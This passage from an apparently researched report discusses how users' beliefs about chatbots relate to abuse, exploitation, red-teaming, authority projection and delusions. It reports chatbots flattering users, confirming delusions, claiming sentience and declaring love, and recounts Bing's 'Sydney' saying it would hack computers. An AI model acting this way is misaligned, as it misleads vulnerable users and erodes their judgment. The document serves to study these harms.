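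The tone people used with GPT-4o may also have affected how they treated someone else. After using the chatbot, participants imagined they were supervisors and wrote an email to an employee who had forgotten to test a product. Raters scored the emails for hostility on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.08 for participants who had blamed GPT-4o and 1.21 for those who had praised it. The paper reports no such difference from the neutral group, so blaming the chatbot may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder.

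## Insults, exploitation and deliberate testing

The participants who blamed GPT-4o in Bernays and colleagues' experiment were following the researchers' instructions. Many users insult chatbots without being told to, and a common explanation is that they believe nobody is there to be hurt. The same explanation is sometimes given for exploitation, in which people accept an AI's cooperation and give back less than they would give a person, and for deliberate testing, in which they try to make it break its rules.

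Insults, exploitation and deliberate testing need not go together. A courteous user may spend an evening trying to get a forbidden answer, and someone swearing at a chatbot may only want a spreadsheet fixed. The belief that nobody is there could also strongly influence one of these behaviours and hardly affect another.

### Swearing at chatbots

In November 2026, news outlets reported a finding by a company called Searchable that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* calls the study a survey, but Searchable analysed messages people had sent instead of asking them how they behaved. The analysis covered 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* from 24 Канал.

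Abuse was common among users, but only 19.1 of every 10,000 words they wrote were derogatory, or about one in 520. Someone who swore once during the year counts towards the third of users as much as someone who swore every day. The count may also include swear words that people aimed at their own broken code.

Most of the hostility seems to have been frustration. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that 52 per cent of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8 per cent came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. People also swear at printers, so this kind of hostility need not depend on what users believe a chatbot is.

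Searchable also found that chatbots solved 24 per cent of problems when users insulted them and 35 per cent when users did not. 24 Канал presents this as proof that rudeness makes answers worse, but people tend to swear after an answer has failed, so the conversations with insults may simply have involved harder problems. Experiments that add rude phrases to the same questions usually find much smaller effects on accuracy.

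We cannot tell from the messages what their writers believed. A poll of 2,000 Americans provides more direct evidence. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 27 per cent agreed that it is fine to be rude to AI or shout at it because "they have no feelings". Men agreed more often than women (34 and 20 per cent), and in Searchable's data men used 33 per cent more derogatory language. The results are consistent, but they come from different people, and the men who used derogatory language may not be the men who hold that view. The poll also combined a belief about AI with a judgement about rudeness, so someone who thinks that AI has no feelings but that rudeness is a bad habit would have had to disagree.

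Testing whether people are ruder because their partner is a machine requires a comparison with human partners. *Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) compared 100 instant-message conversations between people with 100 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates language models. People swore more at Cleverbot. But the researchers did not assign partners at random, and someone chatting with a friend has different reasons to avoid swearing than someone using a chatbot for amusement.

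### Aggression and the mind people see in a machine

In *Mindless Robots Get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) tested the link between belief and abuse more directly. Psychologists have found that people are more aggressive towards humans they see as having less of a mind, and Keijsers and Bartneck wanted to know whether the same is true of robots. They had participants talk with a virtual robot and measured how much the participants verbally abused it and how much mind they thought it had.

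Participants who saw less mind in the robot responded more aggressively. Later writers usually cite this finding, but it is a correlation. Participants formed their own views of the robot's mind, and someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive to decide that the insult could not have bothered it.

The factors that Keijsers and Bartneck controlled in the experiment gave less clear results. They primed some participants to feel powerful, expecting them to see less mind in the robot, as primed participants had with humans in earlier research, but the priming did not have this effect. They also varied how humanlike the robot was. Among participants primed with power, the less humanlike robot received less abuse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people abuse machines because machines seem mindless.

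A later study by the same researchers, *What's to bullying a bot?* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021), suggests the opposite. It examined 283 conversations with Cleverbot and found that users made more aggressive and sexual remarks when the chatbot behaved in a more humanlike way. The researchers caution that they did not manipulate any variables, so Cleverbot's humanlike replies may not have caused the abuse. Cleverbot learned its replies from earlier users, and answering an insult with an insult can make a program seem very human.

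Children who attacked a robot in a Japanese shopping mall gave reasons that fit the Cleverbot result. In *Why do children abuse robots?*, Nomura, Kanda, Kidokoro and colleagues (2016) interviewed 23 children who had obstructed, insulted or hit the robot. Most regarded it as humanlike, and they said they did it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed it. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing. Their answers deserve some caution because they were young children explaining their misbehaviour to an adult, but few seem to have acted because they thought the robot was merely an object.

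These findings may be compatible if the ability to suffer and the ability to react affect users differently. People may avoid hurting something that can suffer, yet see little point in insulting something that cannot respond. The most tempting target would then be a machine that reacts like a person but that the user believes feels nothing. Shechtman and Horowitz's scripted experiment gives this some indirect support. Participants made remarks about the relationship far more often when they thought their partner was human, and these remarks included hostile ones. This suggests that hostility, too, can be a way of treating a partner as a person.

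This is a conjecture, and it would be hard to test, because people's beliefs about whether an AI can feel and whether it can act on its own tend to change together, as Pauketat and colleagues found.

### Taking advantage of an AI that cooperates

The evidence that people take advantage of machines is much better, because researchers can randomly assign people to play games for money against a human or an AI. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, for example, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

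A player might refuse to cooperate either to protect themselves, because they expect the other player to let them down, or to exploit the other player, whom they expect to cooperate. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to ask players what they expect as well as record what they do.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger, Verba and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments using the prisoner's dilemma, three other well-known games and one new game. Participants cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human, and were more willing to exploit the AI's cooperation for their own gain. Distrust, which the researchers had thought possible, cannot explain the difference, because participants thought the AI was as likely to cooperate as a human.

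People who exploit a machine may be acting on a belief about who gets the money rather than about the machine's mind. A program has no use for money, so a player who keeps the larger share may reasonably think that nobody has lost anything. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines differed greatly in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants knew about it. They then varied this in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and more inclined to return its favours, when they knew that a human would receive its earnings than when they knew that no human would.

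Participants in these games seem to behave differently when they believe nobody is there, at least in the sense that nobody stands to lose. This difference is weak evidence about whether they thought the machine had feelings, since the machine was the same either way.

The tendency to exploit AI may also depend on culture. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had people in Japan and the United States play two of these games. Americans exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while Japanese participants treated both much the same. The researchers connect this difference with guilt, which Japanese participants were more likely to feel after exploiting a machine. It is harder to establish whether guilt restrains people or only follows from how they have already decided to play.

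Most partners in this research were simple programs or imaginary. Dvorak, Stumpf, Fehrler and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people. Participants played games with another person, but ChatGPT sometimes made that person's decisions. When participants knew this, they were less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative. When they were unsure whether ChatGPT or the human had decided, their behaviour did not decline in these ways.

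It is hard to explain this by a belief that nobody gets hurt, because the games still had consequences for the other person. Participants may have felt that they owed less to someone who had left the decision to software, or that a kind choice by ChatGPT did not count as that person's kindness. The results also go beyond exploitation, because participants showed less trust and coordinated less well with ChatGPT, and people gain nothing by failing to coordinate. Some of the decline may therefore have come from uncertainty about what ChatGPT would do. Karpus and colleagues did not find this uncertainty with their AI partners.

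*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) describes another experiment, which did find that some players counted on language models to cooperate. People chose numbers in a guessing game that rewards predicting the other players' guesses. Some explained their choices by saying they expected the models to reason well and, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

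In all of these games, people choose from a few moves and seldom write anything. The results show that people's beliefs about a partner can change how they treat it, but people ordinarily interact with a language model by writing messages. Participants in these experiments could not plead with a chatbot until it gave in, or misrepresent a refund claim to it.

### Why people try to make models misbehave

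Searchable's figures don't measure how much users probe, because a user can probe without swearing. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is the best account of the people who do it, and draws on interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models fail. Security specialists call this *red teaming*, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Some interviewees did it for work, and others in their own time.

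The interviewees' main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm companies might do by releasing the models. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as a non-malicious search for the model's limits. They also stress how much the interviewees relied on sharing and building on each other's findings. None of this requires believing that the model has no mind, since people also test the limits of other people, such as customs officers, as well as of locks and games.

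Inie and colleagues say that red teamers need an "alchemist mindset", a readiness to try things without knowing why they work. This image treats the model as a substance to experiment on, whereas the demon in their title suggests a being with a will of its own that has to be summoned, bargained with and controlled. These images may affect what people write to a model even if they don't believe them, as with Weizenbaum's users, who only pretended that ELIZA was a psychiatrist.

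All the interviewees had already taken up red teaming, so the study cannot show how their ideas about models differ from those of people who never try it. People who volunteer to discuss their attacks with researchers are also unlikely to be malicious.

Chat logs include people who would never volunteer for an interview. Schneider and colleagues, who analysed politeness on a free website with relatively few restrictions, also examined how toxic content arose there. They randomly selected 500 conversations containing at least one message that OpenAI's moderation software had scored as highly toxic, found the most toxic message in each, and read back to see what had led to it. Users had mostly asked for the toxic content or at least provoked it.

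In one conversation, a user asked the model to play an arrogant young woman who enjoyed bullying. The request scored only 0.1 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model's reply scored 0.6 because the user had cast it as an abusive character. This is a clear case of the second link. The logs don't record users' motives, so this user may have been testing what the model would do, writing a story, or enjoying the exchange. A website for trying out models probably attracts more testers than an ordinary chatbot does.

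### Whether a hidden character invites more probing

No one seems to have run an experiment that gives people different beliefs about the same model and then counts how often they try to make it break its rules. The claim that people do this because they think the model has no mind is therefore based on plausibility and on analogy with abuse and exploitation.

The opposite hypothesis is at least as plausible. Someone who regards a chatbot as an elaborate autocomplete may not care much what it can be made to print, while someone who suspects that its politeness hides something has a reason to keep testing it, because each refusal can look like evidence of what is hidden. In 2023, some users of Bing's chatbot went looking for a hidden self. The children in the shopping mall, too, wanted to see how a humanlike robot would react.

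Both hypotheses can be true, since the first is about a missing restraint and the second about a motive. A user might believe both that the system has a secret personality worth drawing out and that no one will suffer if they try. The beliefs may also come after the probing. A user might start probing out of boredom, get a startling reply, and only then begin to suspect that someone is in there. That would be the return link, and a user interviewed months later could easily misremember the order.

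Researchers could describe the same model to different people as a text predictor, an assistant or a performer playing a part, and record what they try. The descriptions would have to avoid suggesting what to try. For example, people told that a chatbot has a concealed personality might look for it because they think the researchers want them to, rather than because they believe it exists.

### Anthropic's rule against abuse

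Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Its *Usage Policy* lists this alongside bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals. Anthropic announced the change on 8 October 2026 in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, and the new policy took effect on 12 November.

The rule is narrower than some headlines implied. According to the CBS News report *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic said it would apply only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative writing, and model testing and research. Most of the swearing that Searchable counted would presumably be exempt as ordinary frustration.

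The exemption for testing does not permit all probing. Another part of the policy bans *jailbreaking*, or getting a model to produce harmful output despite its safeguards, unless Anthropic has authorised it beforehand. A tester may be allowed to insult Claude to study its responses, but coaxing it into a dangerous answer without authorisation breaks the rules even if the user is polite.

Enforcement has to rely largely on what people type. A researcher and a sadist could send Claude the same messages, and their purposes are clear only if something in the conversation or the account reveals them. According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, the main sanction is Claude's ability to end the conversation. The policy's general terms also allow Anthropic to warn users or limit, suspend or terminate their access for any suspected violation.

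Claude could already end persistently abusive conversations before the rule existed. In *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, Ross (2026), a teacher, worries that a chatbot that does this can appear to be expressing feelings, and that punishing students for abusing one would lead them to equate bots with humans. He still models courtesy in class because he thinks habits learned with chatbots can carry over to people, but he wants teachers to explain this reason. If he is right about the students, a rule intended to change how people write to Claude could also change what they think it is. That might lead some people to stop abusing it, but if the Cleverbot conversations are any guide, it might make Claude a more interesting target for others.

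## Users who take the system for an authority or a conscious being

Some users insult a chatbot because they think it can't be hurt. Others obey it as a master, or come to believe that it is conscious and loves them. Few of the experiments described so far involved beliefs this strong, and creating some of them on purpose would be unethical. The best evidence comes from logs of real conversations, though a belief in these logs may be the result of the conversation rather than its cause.

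### Disempowerment and authority projection

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often talking to an AI might leave people less in charge of their own lives, which they call *disempowerment*. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

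Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy ahead of nature when they otherwise wouldn't, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

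A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They also measured four conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely, including *authority projection*, in which the user treats the AI's judgment as superior or final. On their scale, treating the AI as a tool or an equal counts as no authority projection, "you're the expert on this" as mild, "you know better than me" as moderate and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe.

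The researchers used language models to analyse the 1.5 million conversations instead of reading them themselves. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on every measure and described what had happened in it. Software then grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster. The phrases in the summaries are illustrative, so users may not have typed those exact words.

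Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ones. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" from Opus passes whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". They caution against treating their figures as precise rates.

### How common severe cases were

Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its own summary of the study:

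| Measure | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis, for example | 1 in 300 |
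| Attachment | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Personal subjects carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

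Moderate authority projection occurred in roughly 1 in 8,500 conversations, and severe cases were about twice as common. If users gradually moved from trusting the AI to submitting to it, we would expect more moderate cases than severe ones. Many of the severe cases may therefore have started differently, for example as role-play between a master and a servant.

### Users who call the AI "Master"

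In one cluster that fits this explanation, users addressed Claude as "Master", called themselves its servant, dog or possession, and asked its permission with phrases such as "may this subordinate ask". Some did this once, and others for more than 100 exchanges. They deferred to Claude on relationships, money and how to handle their emotions, and described themselves as useless without it.

The cluster also included creative role-play and scenarios in which the user acted as a pet. Someone who types "Master" may see Claude as an authority or as a character in a game they are directing. Even a user who is only playing might act on the answer if they ask their pretend master whether to leave a partner.

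Opus also mistakenly rated some conversations as authority projection even though the user gave the orders and required Claude to say "Master". These reversed cases were the second most common type among the 539 conversations in which Sharma and colleagues examined the roles. In the most common type, users treated Claude as an expert, mentor or adviser, sometimes with a title such as "Sensei", and asked it for direction on their careers, relationships and lives. Owner or master roles for Claude came third, ahead of divine figures and of parents or partners.

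### Authority projection and disempowering replies

Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with authority projection, and also in those with any of the other three conditions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when authority projection was more severe. Of the four conditions, authority projection and attachment were the most strongly associated with these signs.

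This association may not show that treating an AI as an authority draws more harmful replies from it, because the measures overlap. Opus rated value judgment distortion partly by whether the user had handed moral questions to Claude, and action distortion by whether the user had handed over decisions. A user who writes "you know better than me, tell me what to do" could therefore raise the scores for both authority projection and disempowerment potential, whatever Claude replied. The scale for reality distortion describes the AI's behaviour, so it would be a better test, but Sharma and colleagues report the association only for all three kinds of disempowerment potential combined.

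In the cluster summaries, users in conversations with reality distortion potential typically looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude supplied it with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built on it. One group developed vague suspicions into elaborate accounts of surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies. Most of these clusters escalated as the conversation went on. When users asked for moral verdicts or for scripts to send to other people, the pattern usually stayed stable. They asked one question after another, much as people do when they request everyday decisions, without handing over more and more decisions.

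Anthropic describes the typical case as people "voluntarily ceding" their judgment, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". The phrase "voluntarily ceding" may understate Claude's part. The trial of three versions of GPT-4o suggested that confident verdicts encourage users to ask for more of them. If this is also true of Claude, users hand over their judgment partly because of how Claude behaves.

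### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having actually made judgments or taken actions that were not their own. This is unsurprising, because such signs often include regret. For example, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them rated their conversations above average, presumably because they did not think the beliefs were false.

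Only a minority of users give these ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during such training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers. Selecting the replies that the scoring model scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were. Training with this scoring model would therefore do little to stop Claude from accepting the authority that a user gives it.

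Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Logs from people who had delusions

The Claude study covered a very large number of conversations, almost all of them ordinary. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead examined chat logs from 19 people whose use of chatbots had gone badly wrong. Some had answered a survey seeking volunteers who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

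The 19 people's logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person supplied nearly a third of the messages, and five supplied a single conversation each. When the model was recorded, it was usually GPT-4o. Many participants came to believe that they had made revolutionary discoveries in physics or mathematics, that they had supernatural powers, or that the chatbot was sentient. One, who thought the chatbot was sentient and had declared love for it, died by suicide while messaging it.

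Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for the content of messages. The codes for chatbot messages covered flattery, expressions of love or friendship, claims to be sentient, endorsement of delusions, and responses to talk of suicide or violence. Those for user messages included romantic interest, loneliness, delusional beliefs, and treating the chatbot as a person. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted.

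Human judges checked 560 of these decisions, and the majority of judges agreed with Gemini 77.9 per cent of the time. Reliability varied between codes. The judges agreed with 13 of the 14 sampled messages Gemini had marked as chatbot claims of sentience, but with only 7 of the 12 it had marked as users implying that the chatbot was sentient.

On average across the participants, 21.2 per cent of chatbot messages claimed or implied sentience, and all but one person received such messages repeatedly. This figure includes statements such as "I love you" and "I wanted this to happen", so outright claims of consciousness made up a smaller share. Some messages came close to saying that the chatbot was alive, such as "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

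### Romance, sentience and the length of conversations

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person with feelings or rights at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it in more than four messages. The chatbot was more likely to claim sentience within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest (3.9 times the overall odds) or treated it as a person (2.3 times).

This is what we would expect if users' beliefs shape their messages and those messages shape the replies. But the overall odds also cover conversations about screenplays, careers and physics. In a long romantic role-play, both sides write affectionately throughout, so a loving message from the user will usually precede a loving one from the chatbot even if the first did not cause the second. A stronger test would compare moments within the same conversation.

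Moore and colleagues also examined whether certain messages predicted longer conversations. They counted how many messages followed each one, then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position, such as halfway through the conversation. After an expression of romantic interest by either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50 per cent longer.

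These results cannot establish that love and claims of sentience keep people talking, because the method compares messages at the same relative position in conversations of different lengths. A message halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. The comparison therefore shows only that romance and claims of sentience occur in longer conversations. These topics may prolong the conversation or take a long time to arise. Some of the difference may also come from users who had both longer and more romantic conversations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

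### A model of influence in both directions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the order of events in what appear to be the same 19 people's logs. The only fact they kept about each message was whether Gemini had judged that it endorsed a delusion. Gemini judged that 15.3 per cent of users' messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbots' messages did.

Their statistical model estimates how far earlier delusional messages raise the odds that the next message will be delusional too. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The model has four paths of influence, from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, and from each of them to their own later messages. It works in three steps:

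1. Each delusional message adds 1 to a running total for each path that starts from its writer.
2. Every time the affected speaker writes a message, the total shrinks by a fixed proportion. If *z* is the old total, *u* is the number of new delusional messages and *λ* is the rate of decay, the new total is *e*^(−*λ*) × (*z* + *u*).
3. The model multiplies each total by a number for the strength of that path and adds the results to the speaker's starting tendency to write delusional messages. The sum is the logarithm of the odds that the speaker's next message will be delusional.

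Mehta and colleagues chose the strengths and decay rates that best fitted the logs. With their average estimates, a chatbot has about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion when no earlier message has done so, and about a 21 per cent chance after one delusional message from the user. A user's chance rises from about 5 per cent to about 8 per cent after one delusional message from the chatbot.

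The same estimates show how quickly the influence of a single delusional message fades. The figures are the number by which it multiplies the odds for the affected speaker's next three messages:

| Path of influence | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| User to self | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |
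| Chatbot to self | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |

The strongest immediate effect is the user's effect on the chatbot, but this is nearly gone by the third message. The user and the chatbot each influence their own later messages for longer than they influence each other's.

The effects of repeated delusional messages accumulate because each new message arrives before the influence of earlier ones has faded. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, its own past messages would eventually multiply the odds of it doing so again by more than 50, while a user who endorsed one in every message would raise those odds only about fivefold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

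They also measured how long a path's accumulated influence tended to stay above its usual level once it had risen. This persistence was detectable for 17 messages in the chatbot's influence on itself, 10 in the user's influence on themselves, nine in the chatbot's influence on the user, and four in the user's influence on the chatbot, counting only messages by the affected speaker. More than half the effect of a single chatbot message on the user is gone after one message, so the nine-message figure does not describe how long one message sways a user. Influence lasts longer when new delusional messages add to it.

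### What the model can say about causes

To test whether chatbots only echo their users, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second version of the model without the path from chatbot to user. This version fit the logs much less well, which means the chatbot's messages helped predict the user's next message even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

Mehta and colleagues stress that prediction is weaker than causation. Suppose a conversation moves from gardening to telepathy, which the user has believed in all along. The chatbot may endorse telepathy first because it answers immediately, and the user may do so a message later. The chatbot's message would then predict the user's without having influenced it.

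Gemini's labelling could also account for some of the apparent influence. Gemini was given the three previous messages, so it may have been more likely to label "Yes, exactly" as delusional after a delusional reply. Such labelling errors would produce the same pattern as real influence.

The chatbot plausibly influences itself, because its own earlier messages are part of the text it responds to. But users may be responsible for some of this apparent influence. A user who keeps asking "What does the lattice want?" invites the chatbot to continue a delusion each time, even if no single message endorses one. The statistical model doesn't measure what users ask for, so its estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself would include the effect of these questions.

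### Where the beliefs came from

Moore and colleagues' summaries of the cases show that the beliefs started in different ways, and that some users contributed a great deal themselves. One gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, and pasted the result into many new conversations. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The user's pasted messages very probably drew out this behaviour, although the chatbot had written the first version.

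In other cases the replies seem to have come before the belief. One user began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character that the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a character and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters. A third brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims of "emergence". The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering something secret had put them in danger. That conversation is hard to explain as a chatbot merely reflecting what its user already believed.

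The same belief may also draw a declaration of love from one model and a correction from another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports research assistants' notes on test conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. According to the notes, GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told one simulated user to "stay with me", while GPT-5 calmed a user's more delusional impulses and avoided claiming consciousness. GPT-5 was not consistently better, since another note describes it continuing to entertain ideas it could have rejected.

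The participants may also have developed delusions anyway. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. In 15 of the 19 logs, Gemini marked at least five messages in which users mentioned a mental health diagnosis of their own. This is limited evidence of prior illness, because the code included self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, and human judges agreed with Gemini on only 6 of the 10 sampled messages it had marked.

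The evidence suggests that users and chatbots influence each other. Users' messages clearly affect what a chatbot writes, and in several cases the chatbot introduced or defended ideas the user had not started with. Nobody knows how much harm the replies added, because there is no way to observe how the same people would have fared with a chatbot that disagreed. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to test this by trying to induce delusions. A milder experiment could vary whether a chatbot talks about its own feelings and measure how much users' beliefs about its sentience change.

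### What the logs leave out about ordinary users

The two studies of delusions included only people who had already experienced delusions, so they don't measure how risky it is to believe that a chatbot is conscious. Many people may have received an affectionate message from GPT-4o and found it funny, or believed for years that a chatbot had feelings without coming to harm, but they would have had no reason to join a support group or send their logs to researchers. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to follow people who hold such beliefs and see how many develop problems.

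The Claude study includes ordinary users, but it counts conversations rather than people. A rate of 1 in 3,900 for severe authority projection could come from many users who each did it once or from a few who did it every day. The study also detects a belief only when a user expresses it. A user who treats every answer as final may never write "you know better than me", and would look the same in the logs as one who checks each answer elsewhere.

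Claude's rates may not apply to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but the number for any given chatbot could be much higher or lower.

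## Bing's Sydney and the user who asked for its shadow self

Some people in the delusion studies received declarations of love from a chatbot they had come to think was conscious. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, received the best-known declaration of this kind, though he did not think the chatbot was conscious. On 14 February 2023, he spent two hours with the chat feature Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, to test what it was allowed to say. By the end, it was telling him that he did not love his wife.

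### The conversation

The order of events comes from Roose's column, which The Irish Times also ran as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). The remark about feeling sad and angry comes from a Fortune news report (2023). The table's middle column classifies the wording of Roose's messages, not his beliefs.

| What Roose wrote | Addressed to | What Bing replied |
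|---|---|---|
| Asked its name | A tool | It was Bing, "a chat mode of Microsoft Bing search" |
| Asked for its internal code name and operating instructions | Either | It politely declined |
| Chatted about abilities it might like to have, such as seeing images | A character | It was not stressed, but inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry" |
| Introduced the idea of a "shadow self" and pressed it to describe its own | A character | Such a self would think "I'm tired of being a chat mode" and "I want to be alive" |
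| Asked what it would do to satisfy that self | A character | It would hack computers and spread misinformation |
| Kept asking about its desires, for about an hour in all | A character | "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you" |
| Said he was happily married and tried to change the subject | A character | "You're married, but you don't love your spouse" |
| Asked for help buying a rake | A tool | It listed things to consider, with links |

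A user might ask Bing for its code name because they are inspecting the software or because they suspect it has a hidden personality. Roose turned Bing down, but by talking about his marriage he still treated it as a suitor.

The psychologist Carl Jung used "shadow self" for the part of a person that holds their hidden desires. When Bing wrote about wanting to be alive, it was answering a hypothetical question. It wrote that *if* it had a shadow self, that self would have such thoughts. Its lines look like a confession when they are quoted without that condition.

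Roose had not asked for Bing's declaration of love, which he said came "out of nowhere", but he had been asking about secrets since his second question. Bing introduced the declaration by offering to tell him a secret, which was that its real name was Sydney.

He asked about the rake to see whether Bing could go back to being a search assistant. It did for that reply, but in its last message to him it returned to the earlier subject: "I just want to love you and be loved by you."

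### Long sessions and turn limits

Microsoft published an explanation the night before Roose's column appeared, according to GeekWire. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, the company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or give responses that did not fit its "designed tone". It suggested this happened because a very long session might confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that producing an unintended style this way took a lot of prompting, so most people would not see it.

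If length confuses the model, 40 questions about lawn care should eventually cause trouble too, whereas if the model reflects the user's tone, the content of the messages matters more than their number. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the chat might both have contributed, but said he did not know why Bing had declared its love.

Microsoft soon limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. After five turns, users had to start again with an empty conversation. Microsoft announced the limits in another post under the same title, saying that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

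Microsoft later raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reports that by 1 June 2023 users could have 30 turns per session and 300 per day. Thirty turns was twice the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so the company was presumably relying on other changes by then. In *The new Bing* (2023), a document from April, Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift" and said it was still evaluating other remedies.

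A turn limit works against either cause, because a new conversation has neither a confusing history nor an established tone. Its success would not show which cause was right. Even with the limit, a user can ask for a shadow self in the first message.

### The model as a role-player

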